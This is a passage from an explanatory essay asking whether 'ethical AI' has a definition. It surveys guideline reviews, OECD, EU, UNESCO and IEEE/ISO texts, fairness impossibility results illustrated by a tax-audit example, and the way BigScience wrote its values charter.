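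More recent work has covered more documents, with broadly similar results. Gornet and colleagues started with 730 documents and kept 436 that were accessible, final, in English, about AI ethics, and prescriptive, meaning that they state how AI ought to be. Four people classified the documents, and their classifications agreed well in a check on a tenth of them. The team then used software to analyse the full texts, whereas earlier reviewers had identified themes by reading.

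The software grouped the vocabulary into three broad kinds, which the team calls technical, regulatory, and innovation and business. The same groups appeared when the researchers reran the analysis on only the documents that matched their keywords for transparency, and again when they did this for trust. They infer that engineers, regulators and businesses now all use these words. Explainability, however, remained mostly a technical subject. These results concern only vocabulary, because counting which words occur together cannot show whether two writers mean the same thing by "trust". About 280 documents matched "trust" but only 78 matched "justice and fairness", whereas Jobin and colleagues, reading by hand, had found far more documents that discussed justice and fairness than trust.

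*Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) compares the approaches of the European Union, the United States, China and the IEEE, an engineers' association that also writes standards. It reports substantial convergence on transparency, fairness, privacy and accountability, but concludes that no single set of principles has become universal. *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools, Mark Frameworks, and the Implementation Chasms* (2026) names nearly the same core principles and repeats the complaint that many guidelines are abstract and "toothless". Seven years after the first reviews, researchers are still asking what these shared principles require.

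Governments have moved closer together in some respects. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026) compares national AI strategies with regional ones. Countries in the African Union follow their regional strategy most closely. Members of the European Union agree on regulation and economic goals but diverge on human-centred principles such as diversity and inclusion. This divergence is surprising because the EU has produced more official text on AI ethics than any other region. However, these strategies are meant to promote and regulate AI, and a government can leave out a principle because it has already dealt with it elsewhere.

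The language gap has not closed either. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of research on making AI systems act on human values, covers only papers in English. The review acknowledges that the research it analysed neglected non-Western ethical systems, and that its own team being Western made this worse.

### How the public ranks the same values

The people affected by AI may have different priorities from the institutions that write guidelines for it. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues tested this in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (2022). They surveyed 743 people chosen to represent the American population, 755 crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) and 175 AI practitioners about how important various values were for AI systems.

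The practitioners rated the values as less important overall than the public did, and they emphasised different ones. Women and Black respondents rated the values as more important than other respondents did. Politically liberal respondents were the most likely to put fairness first, although the researchers had expected this of people who had experienced discrimination. The study covers one country, and its sample of practitioners is small. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that a charter written by engineers reflects what the public would have chosen, even if both groups would approve of every item.

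*The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) extends the question to four countries. Participants chose between hypothetical AI systems that differed in how well they met eleven ethical principles, so they had to trade some principles against others. This tests priorities better than a rating scale, on which a person can call everything very important. Privacy, fairness and transparency ranked highest overall, a result close to the lists in the guidelines. But the order changed with the country and the system's purpose, and the largest group of participants cared little about the principles and preferred to leave them to regulators.

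Together, the surveys suggest that most people recognise the same values but would trade them off differently. A project that copies the five common principles into its charter therefore avoids controversy, but it has not yet made the choices on which its members or users are likely to disagree.

### What official bodies have adopted

Several official texts on AI ethics already existed when the multimodal group wrote its charter in May 2022. In May 2019, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had adopted the first AI principles agreed between governments. Under these principles, AI should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and democratic values, be transparent, robust and safe, and have someone accountable for it. The OECD revised the text in 2024 to address generative AI, adding material on false information, environmental sustainability and ways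 to override or shut down a system that causes harm. By then, 47 governments and organisations, including the European Union, had signed up. Their commitment is political, since an OECD recommendation has no legal force.

The OECD has an official definition of an "AI system" but not of "ethical AI". Its members described the AI they wanted as "trustworthy" and set out principles for it. AI4People's *Towards an Ethics by Design Approach for AI* (2024) quotes the November 2023 version of the OECD definition, which says that an AI system is machine-based and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. European lawmakers later used a very similar definition in the AI Act. Governments can therefore agree on a definition in this field when they need one to decide which products a rule covers.

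The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI came closest to a definition. The glossary of its April 2019 guidelines explains "ethical AI" as AI whose development and use ensure "compliance with ethical norms", including fundamental rights, ethical principles and related core values. The guidelines describe trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and derive seven requirements from four ethical principles. The group added a checklist for developers in 2020.

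This entry has the form of a definition, but it replaces the question of what makes AI ethical with the question of which norms are ethical. It is also not official. The group consisted of independent experts, the entry expressly applies only to the group's own document, and a notice states that the guidelines do not represent the Commission's position. The Commission welcomed the seven requirements, and the preamble to the AI Act of 2024 mentions them as non-binding principles. The Act's list of legal definitions does not include "ethical AI" or "trustworthy AI", although one of the Act's stated purposes is to promote trustworthy AI.

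UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, has the widest membership of the bodies that have taken up the subject. Its 193 member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. The Recommendation sets out four values and ten principles, and proposes policies in areas such as education, health and the environment. Member states do not have to turn it into law, but UNESCO asks them to report on what they have done, and it offers procedures for assessing a country's readiness and a system's ethical impact. The United States was not a member in 2021, rejoined in 2023, and has since given notice that it will leave at the end of 2026.

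UNESCO declined to settle on a single definition of AI because it would have to change with the technology, and it describes the ethics of AI as systematic reflection within an evolving and multicultural framework. On this approach, a final definition of ethical AI would be a mistake. *A Framework for Ethical AI at the United Nations* (Hogenhout, 2021), a paper for the UN's technology office that does not represent official policy, takes a similar view. It says "there is no single truth for ethics", since standards differ between cultures and change with time, but still recommends that the UN adopt principles. In 2022, the heads of the UN's agencies endorsed ten principles for the agencies' use of AI, based on UNESCO's.

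#### A funding rule that requires AI to be "ethical"

Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme for 2021 to 2027, makes ethical AI a condition of funding. EU Grants' *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021) tells applicants that all AI-based systems and techniques "must be ethical" and must comply with the principles and values in the EU's treaties and its Charter of Fundamental Rights. Slides by Karatzas (2022) show AI as a new entry in the list of ethical issues that applicants must check, and state that funded projects must exercise due diligence on whether their AI is trustworthy. Funded research groups accept ethical obligations in their grant agreements.

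Applicants can find out what "ethical" means in *Ethics By Design and Ethics of Use Approaches for Artificial Intelligence* (Dainow and Brey, 2021), which lists six principles: human agency, privacy and data governance, fairness, well-being, transparency, and accountability and oversight. Each principle comes with requirements, many with the word "MUST" in capitals. For example, a research proposal must explain how the team will ensure that its data about people represent the target population or are sufficiently neutral, and a chatbot must make clear to users that they are dealing with an AI system. The second part of the guidance assigns tasks to each stage of development.

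This is much more exact than the multimodal charter, particularly on fairness. Dainow and Brey require that procedures not disadvantage particular people or groups and that the system not foster discrimination, but they add that fairness does not demand identical outcomes. A team would know which questions to ask, though it could still argue about a particular case.

Yet the capital letters make the document look more official than it is. According to its opening pages, a panel of experts drafted it at the Commission's request, it "does not constitute official EU guidance", and applicants do not have to follow its approach. The published version still contains two reader comments suggesting additions to the privacy section, apparently left in by accident. The detailed explanation of "ethical", a word the binding rule uses without defining, is therefore not binding. The procedure is still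 in use; the *Guide on Ethics Appraisal Procedure in Horizon Europe* (2026) has a section on ethics by design.

#### Standards for the process

Standards bodies have mostly written procedures. The IEEE began with principles and recommendations, in *Ethically Aligned Design*, but its 2021 standard, IEEE 7000, sets out a process. An organisation identifies the people a planned system could affect, finds out which values matter to them, ranks those values, and turns them into requirements that engineers can trace through the design. The standard does not fix the values in advance, so two organisations could follow it and build systems that reflect different priorities. Using it is voluntary unless a customer or regulator demands it.

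The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, published an overview of ethical and societal concerns about AI in 2022. It is a technical report and contains no requirements. Their 2023 standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and an outside auditor can certify that the organisation meets them. The organisation must have an AI policy, assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, and keep improving how it manages them. A certificate shows that the organisation has such a process, but gives little evidence of whether a particular model is ethical.

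The two bodies' shared vocabulary for AI does define "trustworthiness", as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a way that others can verify. An auditor can apply this definition, but it makes the standard depend on what stakeholders expect. A repressive government could consider a surveillance system trustworthy if it did exactly what the government wanted. This meaning of trustworthiness therefore cannot serve as a definition of ethical AI, although organisations often use "trustworthy" and "ethical" interchangeably.

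### A verdict on each claim

The claim that there is no consensus is right about the definition but too broad about the principles. By 2022, three of the four reviews had shown that most published guidelines shared a small set of headings, and the multimodal group drew on these when it chose transparency and fairness. A more accurate claim would have been that institutions in wealthy countries broadly agree on which values to name, but nobody has shown that they agree on what those values require or which should give way when they conflict. The reviews of 2025 and 2026 give no reason to change that assessment.

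The claim that there is no official definition holds up better. The European expert group's glossary entry comes closest to an exception, but it has no official standing and too little content to decide a case. Since then, the OECD has revised its principles, the EU has passed a law on AI, and ISO has published a standard that companies can be certified against, all without defining the term. A team that wants to call its model ethical can cite recognised principles or a recognised procedure, but it still has to explain what it means by the word.

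## Why agreement on principles leaves the definition open

People use the phrase "ethical AI" for at least four things. Some mean a system that behaves well, for instance one that answers honestly and refuses to help with a crime. Others mean a system made in an acceptable way, from data its developers had a right to use. The phrase can also refer to how people use a system. In applications for Horizon Europe grants, it means a system that satisfies a stated list of requirements.

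A model can be ethical in one sense but not in another. For example, a model might behave well, describing photographs accurately and declining to guess who is in them, but fail on how it was made because its developers copied the training photographs from artists' websites without asking. A charity might use the model to describe pictures to blind people, while a police force uses an identical copy to track peaceful protesters by their clothing. The model would also pass the charity's ethics checklist if the checklist covered accuracy and safety but not consent.

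Two people who argue about this model may only be talking about different things, one about its answers and the other about its training data. A short conversation would clear that up. But if both know the whole history and still disagree about whether the benefit to blind users outweighs the wrong done to the artists, more facts about the model may not settle the argument.

Under the question "What does ethical AI look like?", Hugging Face's ethics page sorts projects into six categories (rigorous, consentful, socially conscious, sustainable, inclusive and inquisitive) instead of defining the term. A rigorous project, for example, is one whose developers examine the cases in which it fails, protect privacy through security measures and tell users about its limitations. A developer can claim one label without claiming the rest, which is more modest than calling a model ethical. But the page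 sets no threshold for any label and gives no way to combine the six into an overall judgment.

### Essentially contested concepts

The philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, tried to explain why people never stop arguing about what words such as "art" and "democracy" mean. He thought such disputes could be genuine, with respectable arguments on each side, even though no argument could end them.

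He illustrated this with an imaginary championship in a game like skittles. There are no points, judges or fixed seasons, and the champions are the team that plays best. One team specialises in speed, another in direction, another in swerve. Each team's supporters call it "the champions" and try to win over everyone else. To settle the matter, they would have to agree on how much speed counts compared with direction, which is what they disagree about.

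Gallie gave seven conditions for an essentially contested concept. The first five in the table describe such a concept, and he added the last two to distinguish it from a word that merely causes confusion because people use it for different things.

| Gallie's condition | Does "ethical AI" meet it? |
|---|---|
| The term credits someone with a valued achievement | Yes, since calling a system ethical is praise |
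| The achievement has several parts, but people value it as a whole | Yes; the parts include the data, the behaviour and the uses |
| People can rank the parts differently without absurdity | Yes, as with the blind users and the artists |
| The achievement can change with circumstances in unpredictable ways | Yes; the OECD had to revise its principles for generative AI |
| Each side knows that others contest its use, and sees something of their criteria | Partly; researchers usually do, but advertisers may not |
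| All sides accept the authority of an original exemplar | Doubtful |
| Competition between the uses plausibly helps to sustain or develop the achievement | Possible, but hard to show |

The main difficulty in applying Gallie's account to "ethical AI" is finding a shared exemplar. Gallie required one because, without it, people who seem to disagree about a concept might be using different concepts. He allowed the exemplar to be quite loose, and for democracy he accepted a long tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality. But no AI system has a comparable standing as the model of an ethical one. Someone could propose medical ethics as the tradition, since many AI guidelines resemble its principles, but medical ethics grew out of the treatment of patients and offers little guidance on issues such as artists' rights over training data.

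"Ethical AI" therefore seems to be partly a confused term and partly a contested one. Separating its four senses removes much of the confusion. The remaining disagreement is mostly about the meaning of the values it includes, and fairness fits Gallie's account better than the whole phrase does. Gallie discussed two rival descriptions of social justice: giving people what they merit, and sharing out the products of cooperation so that everyone who takes part can live decently.

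Other writers have since applied the idea to neighbouring terms. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that "artificial general intelligence" has several of the properties Gallie described. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) calls ethical inquiry itself essentially contested, because its practitioners disagree about methods and standards as well as moral questions. If that is right, a project cannot simply ask philosophers for the correct definition. The label is easy to overuse, since anyone who finds a definition hard to write can call the concept essentially contested and stop trying. That is a good reason to check Gallie's conditions one by one.

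### Shared words as placeholders

Most published guidelines name the same few principles, and some scholars worry that this agreement is misleading. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) asks whether the shared terms are "placeholders" that conceal disagreement. He worries that people who accept the same principle may mean different things by it, though he doesn't mind if they accept it for different reasons. For instance, two people can agree that AI must be fair while only one of them thinks fairness covers who gains and who loses.

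Mittelstadt (2019) explains in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that charters written for people with very different interests use abstract words that everyone can accept, such as "fairness". Developers must then turn a principle into a more specific norm, and the norm into a requirement for a particular system. They make a choice about values at each step, and agreement on the original principle does not justify that choice, so people can agree to "fairness" without agreeing to the error rates an engineer later picks.

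Medicine also relies on vague principles, but Mittelstadt thinks doctors are better placed than AI developers to work with them. Doctors share a basic aim, the patient's health, and their profession has a long record of difficult cases. Ethics committees, medical boards and courts also help decide what the principles require. AI developers have no equivalent of the patient whose interests come first, and those in companies work under pressure to cut costs. Mittelstadt adds that signing a vague code can improve a company's reputation at no cost and give politicians a reason not to regulate.

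He concedes that vagueness can be useful, because it lets people adapt a principle to their own setting. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026) agrees, and gives work against human trafficking as an example of a field where developers need particular care over what their data can show and whom their system might harm. Nobody could write rules for every such field in advance. The placeholder argument is therefore strongest against organisations that stop at the principle. A team that explains what it means by "fair" in its own project has largely answered it.

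### A worked example: two kinds of fairness

Reasonable definitions of fairness conflict even when a team states them exactly. Suppose a tax office uses a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, to flag returns for audit. It checks 1,000 returns from each of two regions, A and B. The base rate, or share of returns with a serious error, is 50% in A and 20% in B. In both regions, the classifier catches 80% of the returns with errors and wrongly flags 20% of the correct ones.

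| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Returns with a serious error | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, flagged | 400 (80%) | 160 (80%) |
| Correct returns | 500 | 800 |
| Of these, wrongly flagged | 100 (20%) | 160 (20%) |
| All flagged returns | 500 | 320 |
| Share of flagged returns that contain an error | 80% | 50% |

A taxpayer with a correct return has a 20% chance of being audited in either region, so the classifier is fair by this measure. But a flag is much less reliable in B, where half of the people audited filed correct returns. B has many more correct returns, so flagging 20% of them produces more false alarms.

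The office could try to make a flag equally reliable in both regions. To do this while still catching 80% of the errors in B, it would have to cut false alarms there from 160 to 40. Then 160 of 200 flags in B would be right, or 80%, the same as in A. But it would wrongly flag 5% of correct returns in B, so a taxpayer with a correct return in A would be four times as likely to face an audit as one in B.

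A stricter cutoff alone would not achieve this, because the classifier would also catch fewer errors. The office would need better information about B. With that information, the change would spare 120 honest people in B an audit without affecting anyone in A. Calling this less fair is odd, and some people would conclude that equal error rates do not matter in themselves. Others would ask why the office had improved its data for one region and not the other.

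Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the formula behind these figures:

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − false negative rate)

Here p is the base rate, and PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are right. The false positive rate is the share of correct returns that the classifier wrongly flags, and the false negative rate is the share of errors it misses. For region B with a PPV of 80%, the formula gives a false positive rate of 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5%. If two groups have different base rates but the same PPV and false negative rate, their false positive rates must differ. The one useful exception is a classifier that never wrongly flags a correct return, because both sides of the equation are then zero.

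Chouldechova was responding to a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as comparable white defendants to be rated high risk. Northpointe, which made the tool, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova examined the records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida. Within two years, 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants had reoffended. With reoffending rates that far apart, both findings could be true, and no change to the cutoff for a high-risk rating would have satisfied both sides.

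Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for systems that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. They considered three conditions:

- calibration within groups: of the people in each group who receive a score of, say, 70%, about 70% turn out to be positive cases;
- balance for the positive class: people who are positive cases have the same average score in both groups;
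- balance for the negative class: people who are not positive cases also have the same average score in both groups.

All three fairness conditions can hold together only if the system predicts perfectly or the two groups have the same base rate. The result applies to a human judge as much as to a program. Similarly, a system can nearly meet all three only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups' base rates are nearly equal.

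#### How far the proofs reach

The conflict can be small in practice. *Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025) cites a study by Bell and colleagues, who tested 18 real datasets and found many models that were roughly fair by several incompatible measures at once. The tax example shows how this can happen. If the classifier wrongly flagged only 1% of correct returns and still caught 80% of the errors, a flag would be right 99% of the time in A and 95% in B. Most people would accept that gap. But the office would also have to consider that about 17% of the cleared returns in A would still contain an error, compared with about 5% in B.

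Researchers have also found ways around the proofs by changing the assumptions behind them. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes one method that requires the scores to be calibrated but requires equal error rates only for the final decisions. Adding more criteria does not remove the problem. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) points out that any two of equal selection rates, equal error rates and calibration conflict when base rates differ, and it extends the analysis to any finite checklist.

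The proofs show that a team usually has to choose between measures of fairness, but they don't show that fairness has no correct definition. A philosopher could argue that fairness requires only calibration without contradicting the mathematics. As Chouldechova notes, fairness is a social and ethical concept, "not a statistical one". The purpose of the system can guide the team's choice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that missed cases may matter most in a screening test that leads to a second look, and false alarms in a decision to detain someone. A doctor who reads a risk score needs it to be calibrated.

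### Equal treatment in the 2022 charter

The multimodal group defined fairness as the equal treatment of all human beings. At least three people in the tax office could claim to follow this definition in different ways. One would apply the same rule to everyone, regardless of region. Course notes from the University of Toronto use "anti-classification" for a similar requirement, that two people who differ only in a protected characteristic should get the same output. A colleague might want honest taxpayers everywhere to face the same risk of an audit, and an auditor might want flags to be equally reliable in every region.

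The office cannot generally satisfy all three. Equal error rates across regions may require a different cutoff for each region, and then two people with the same score would receive different decisions because of where they live. The charter's definition therefore permits incompatible policies.

Language makes it even harder for an international team to agree on a definition. According to *AI Fairness in Practice* (2024), "fairness" has dozens of interpretations in English, including honesty, consistency and equality, and is notoriously difficult to translate.

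The proofs do not apply directly to the group's model, which writes text about images, but they become relevant when someone adapts it to sort people or their pictures. The group had such systems in mind, since Hugging Face gives racism in predictive policing as an example of a bias to look for. Base rates in policing are open to question because arrest records depend partly on where officers patrol, so a team could balance its figures perfectly and still build on unfair data. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes a similar failure in hiring. After researchers adjusted the data to give the groups equal base rates, the results looked fair by the usual measures, but data from an audit study revealed a remaining gap of about 10%.

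### Ways to proceed without a definition

#### An overlapping consensus

The political philosopher John Rawls used the term "overlapping consensus" for agreement on principles among people who accept them for different religious or philosophical reasons. Gabriel considers applying this idea to AI. A utilitarian, who judges actions by how much happiness they produce, and a Catholic could both reject a model that gives out private addresses, but they would explain differently why it is wrong.

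Gabriel thinks it is too early to claim such a consensus for AI. The consensus would have to include people from many more cultures, give concrete guidance, and last once people had seen the principles in practice. The tax example shows how hard it is to give concrete guidance, since the utilitarian and the Catholic could both endorse fairness without knowing which row of the table to equalise. An overlapping consensus seems more achievable for specific prohibitions, such as those in the 2022 content policy, than for a definition of ethical AI.

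#### Human rights

Human rights are the most developed attempt at a common basis. States have written them into international law, and Gabriel notes that scholars have found support for them in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. They would rule out some systems that a local majority might accept, such as one that helps a government persecute a minority.

Human rights give less help with ordinary design decisions. The most widely supported rights forbid harm, which does not settle which goals a developer should pursue. Rights to goods such as health care and education offer more direction but have less support. Human rights law also mainly governs how states treat individuals, so it is not obvious how it applies to a research group or a model. In the tax example, a right to equal treatment would forbid the office to target a region out of prejudice, but would not determine whether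 equal error rates or equally reliable flags mattered more.

#### Value pluralism

Value pluralists hold that there are several basic values, which can't be reduced to one or ranked in a single fixed order. Dai and Xiao apply this view, which they take from Isaiah Berlin, to measures of fairness. They argue that incompatible measures express different moral positions, and that a team which drops one to make its mathematics consistent also excludes the people who hold that position. They want developers to keep all the measures, record the moral reasons for each, and decide how much inconsistency to tolerate. They distinguish pluralism from relativism, the view that all values are equally valid, because a pluralist can still reject some values.

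This describes the disagreement well, and it would have improved the charter's entry on fairness. But Dai and Xiao go too far when they treat each measure as the exact view of a social group. Statisticians devised many of these measures, and few taxpayers have an opinion on positive predictive value. Even if the tax office reports every measure, it must still choose a cutoff, and some people will be worse off as a result. BigScience, which also accepted several values at once, used the Confucian idea of harmony to reconcile them.

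#### Law and democratic procedure

Citizens already have ways to make binding decisions when they disagree, such as courts and elections. *Mapping justice as a plural and contested concept in human–computer interaction* (2026) suggests that designers could imitate how society works through contested concepts.

Law can set a precise test for discrimination. The four-fifths rule in American employment law treats a hiring process as evidence of discrimination if it selects members of a protected group at less than 80% of the rate for the most favoured group. Suppose the classifier in the example chose job applicants for interview instead of tax returns for audit, and B were a protected group. It would select 50% of A and 32% of B, a ratio of 64%. The employer would fail the test even though the classifier's error rates were equal.

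American employers can use this to decide what to check, but it does not show that the law defines fairness correctly. Some laws have been deeply unjust, and a model on a public website reaches people under many legal systems.

Gabriel describes the problem of choosing values for AI as "political not metaphysical". He sees voting and public discussion as ways to give principles legitimacy, meaning that people have a reason to accept them even if they would have chosen others. But someone has to decide who may vote and whether individuals or states are represented, and economists have proved that every method of combining individual rankings violates at least one condition that seems reasonable.

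Rawls's veil of ignorance replaces an actual vote with a thought experiment about what people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. Gabriel thinks they would want safe AI, some human control, and perhaps priority for the worst off. These principles are still too general to set a cutoff. A vote by the taxpayers of both regions could set one, and the losers would at least have had a say. But a small research project can rarely organise such a vote for everyone its model might affect.

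### Whether "no consensus" excuses any choice

A sceptic could object that if nobody can define ethical AI, a company may define it however it likes and claim that its model qualifies. Similarly, the tax office could calculate several measures of fairness and publish only the one that made it look good. It could then defend that choice by citing the sentence about "no consensus" in the 2022 charter.

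One reply is that people can still hold a project to the definition it states. If the office promises that honest taxpayers will run the same risk of an audit in both regions, and a journalist finds rates of 20% and 5%, the office has broken its promise. The journalist can show this from the promise and the figures, without a theory of justice, and the office cannot defend itself by pointing out that philosophers disagree about justice.

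This reply has two limits. First, consistency does not make a definition good, because a project can keep a promise that was too weak to be worth making. Second, the promise must be precise enough that people can tell when it has been broken. The multimodal group's definition of fairness is barely that precise, because a defender could switch to another reading of "equal treatment" whenever a test went badly. The record that the group promised to keep gave it a chance to add the missing detail later.

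Gallie's work also suggests that disagreement about the best use of a word does not make every use acceptable. The rival teams in his example differ over speed and direction, but a team that never bowled could not call itself the champions. Similarly, people who disagree about which error rates to equalise can agree that a system built to insult one ethnic group is unfair. Gallie thought that an argument could have force even for people it did not persuade. The auditor who cares most about reliable flags can support a policy and still accept that a fourfold risk to honest people in one region counts against it. When a project publishes its reasons along with its definition, outsiders can dispute those reasons and may win the argument.

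## How a project agrees on its values and handles conflicts between them

Ethical AI has no agreed definition, so a project has to choose its own values, and its members may disagree about them. BigScience had to reach agreement among hundreds of volunteers on several continents. Its organisers later described how they wrote their charter, but because they ran the process themselves, their accounts are more reliable on the order of events than on how fair the process was.

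### How BigScience wrote its charter

A fairly small group chose the charter's first three values: openness, inclusion and responsibility. In February 2021, Hugging Face staff and French researchers applied for 5 million hours of computing on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer, according to BigScience's *Short history*. BigScience's *Founding members* lists the organisations that designed and ran the machine among the applicants. The project's timeline shows that BigScience only started to involve researchers from other countries that month, so most people who later discussed the charter had no part in choosing these values. All three remained in the final text, and the discussions added diversity and reproducibility, which are compatible with them.

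The organisers divided the project into working groups, 10 at first and eventually 30. The group for ethical and legal scholarship led the work on the charter. According to Akiki and colleagues, the charter's writers settled its scope and general ethical approach before they drafted any values.

Participants then proposed values in a shared document. For several months they met by video every two weeks, and between meetings they exchanged written comments in the document and on Slack. The authors found it important to use both formats. Live meetings helped when people became emotional about what the values meant, but they were hard to schedule with participants on every continent, who could take part more easily in writing.

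Getting many members involved took considerable effort. Engagement rose after the first draft because people then had something concrete to discuss. The people who wrote that draft probably had more influence than those who joined later, since it is easier for a commenter to change a definition than to replace the list of values.

Experts in applied ethics and law made the final revision, and members adopted the latest version through a questionnaire. Akiki and colleagues admit that the questionnaire left less room to discuss individual points, but it reached people who had no time for ethical debate. They do not report how many members answered or how many disagreed. The charter allowed members who disagreed to object "at appropriate times and places", but this phrase does not specify who would hear the objection or whether the text might change as a result.

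The organisers aimed for consensus in the project's other decisions too. Members kept talking until they had dealt with all the major objections, even if some still preferred another outcome, so Jernite and colleagues distinguish this from unanimity. In a few cases, they gave up and asked a core organiser to decide.

BigCode, the later project on models for code, was clearer about who made the final decision. According to Hughes and colleagues, disputes that members could not resolve went to the head of the working group and, as a last resort, to a steering committee led by one person from each of the two sponsoring companies. Members therefore knew in advance whom they would need to persuade. On paper, this process is less democratic than consensus, but the difference may be small in practice.

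Hugging Face's multimodal group had a much simpler task. Its researchers and engineers worked for the same company, discussed the text among themselves and consulted specialists. The published charter doesn't mention a vote or a right to object. Colleagues on one team can settle a definition in a few conversations, and they must apply the values they choose. But they are also likely to share assumptions that none of them will question.

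The multimodal group's charter lists particular misuses, such as generating personal information. BigScience's charter leaves such a list to the licence, perhaps because a large and varied group finds it easier to agree on broad values than on prohibitions. But two charters are too few to show this, and BigScience's members did eventually accept a licence with a detailed list.

### Why the authors chose harmony

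The BigScience project wanted an ethical approach for its charter that would let members keep different values. It considered three Western traditions: utilitarianism; duty-based ethics, which holds that some acts are required or forbidden whatever their results; and virtue ethics, which asks what a person of good character would do. Jernite and colleagues say that all three work towards a unified definition of values, which did not suit a project with members from many cultures and disciplines. The project chose the Confucian idea of harmony instead.

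In its charter, BigScience quotes the philosopher Chenyang Li, who describes harmony as relational and "always contextual". An old Chinese analogy compares harmony to a soup in which the cook balances different ingredients. Agreement alone would be like adding water to water, which gives no flavour. On this view, people can live or work well together without wanting the same thing, but they do have to adjust to one another.

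The argument against the Western traditions is weak. It fits utilitarianism best, because a utilitarian measures everything by one value, happiness. But W. D. Ross, a British philosopher in the duty-based tradition, argued in 1930 that people have several basic duties with no fixed order between them, which is close to what BigScience wanted. Virtue ethics also recognises many virtues, and some scholars classify Confucius himself as a virtue ethicist. A Confucian idea is not neutral between cultures either, since a volunteer in Ghana has no more reason to accept it than to accept Aristotle's ideas. Choosing a Confucian idea may still have been sensible for a project that wanted to avoid looking Western, but the paper does not give that reason.

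The charter itself also makes little use of harmony. The idea appears in one paragraph of the preamble, none of the values refers to it, and nothing else in the charter depends on that paragraph. The charter doesn't explain how to find a harmonious balance when two values conflict, or how members would know they had found one.

The organisers say that harmony led them to prefer consensus to unanimity and to let each working group adapt the values to its own problems. Value pluralism alone would have supported both decisions, and open-source software projects had long worked by rough consensus without any Confucian theory. Harmony does suggest one further rule that the authors could have written down. Before a group sacrifices one value completely, it should look for an arrangement that keeps something of each.

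### Ends that stay and means that can change

The charter separates intrinsic values, which are worth having for their own sake, from extrinsic values, which are means to them. The project can therefore replace an extrinsic value if it finds a better means. The full text, which Pistilli and colleagues reprint, has five intrinsic values and four extrinsic ones.

| Intrinsic value | What it covers | Extrinsic value that serves it |
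|---|---|---|
| Inclusivity | Equal access without discrimination, and a sense of belonging | Interdisciplinarity: bringing in law, linguistics, philosophy and other fields |
| Diversity | Members from many countries, disciplines and kinds of institution | Multilingualism: building the model for many languages from the start |
| Reproducibility | Other researchers can repeat the experiments | Transparency: presenting the work publicly, sharing meetings, and building tools to examine the artefacts |
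| Openness | Researchers anywhere can join, and the project releases its results with attention to the risks | Accessibility: explaining the work to the public and offering tools that need no programming |
| Responsibility | Each member, and the project as a whole, answers for social and environmental effects | None listed |

When a plan fails, a team can use this distinction to ask whether its members wanted the planned result for itself or for what it would achieve. BigScience's charter, for example, set an immediate goal of covering the world's 20 most spoken languages as a means to diversity. The project depended on native speakers to find and check the texts, and some languages did not have enough volunteers. Jernite and colleagues report that the final collection covered 46 languages, of which only eight were among the world's most widely spoken. The project missed its target but could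 reasonably claim to have served diversity in another way, by including many languages that developers usually neglect.

The charter's division of values into ends and means is less convincing. Researchers want to reproduce an experiment mainly because this reveals mistakes, so reproducibility looks like a means to reliable knowledge. Openness also looks like a means, since few people would value an open model that helped nobody and taught nobody anything. The charter treats transparency as a means to reproducibility, but in their philosophical discussion, Pistilli and colleagues suggest connecting it to accountability.

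A value's category affects how hard it is to change. Akiki and colleagues describe the intrinsic values as "unshakable", so classing a value as intrinsic protects it from later criticism, but Pistilli and colleagues say that members can question even the intrinsic values. The second view fits better with the charter's description of ethics as an ongoing process.

The distinction also doesn't help when two ends conflict. Releasing a language model openly serves openness, but it also lets people misuse the model, which conflicts with responsibility. BigScience released its model to everyone under a licence that restricted its use. In effect, it limited accessibility, one of its means to openness, for the sake of responsibility. BigScience had to judge how much each value mattered in this case, because the two columns don't show this.

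### Who had a say

The charter presents BigScience as a large international community. Several different figures are in circulation, and they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Over 900, from 50 countries | "Researchers and communities" in the project | BigScience's charter |
| Over 1,000 | Volunteer researchers | Pistilli and colleagues |
| Over 1,200 | People who registered and received access to the project's channels | Akiki and colleagues |
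| 365 | People whose direct contributions to the released artefacts the organisers could trace | Akiki and colleagues |
| 308, living in 38 countries | Traced contributors whom the organisers placed on a map | Akiki and colleagues |
| 24 | People who answered the survey at the end | Akiki and colleagues |

The organisers could trace contributions from only about three in ten of those who registered. A press release by GENCI (2022), the French agency that provides the supercomputer, describes "over 1,200 researchers" from 38 countries. The 1,200 is the number who registered, but the count of countries covers only a quarter of them. The registered members may well have lived in more than 38 countries, as the charter's figure of 50 suggests.

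The largest group of contributors lived in the United States. Akiki and colleagues name some of the other countries, including Kenya, Nigeria and Ghana in Africa, but only Brazil in South America. Their figures describe work on the released artefacts, not on the charter, so they could include people who never read the charter and leave out people who argued about it for months. The number of people who shaped the values is therefore unknown, and it was probably much smaller than any of the headline figures.

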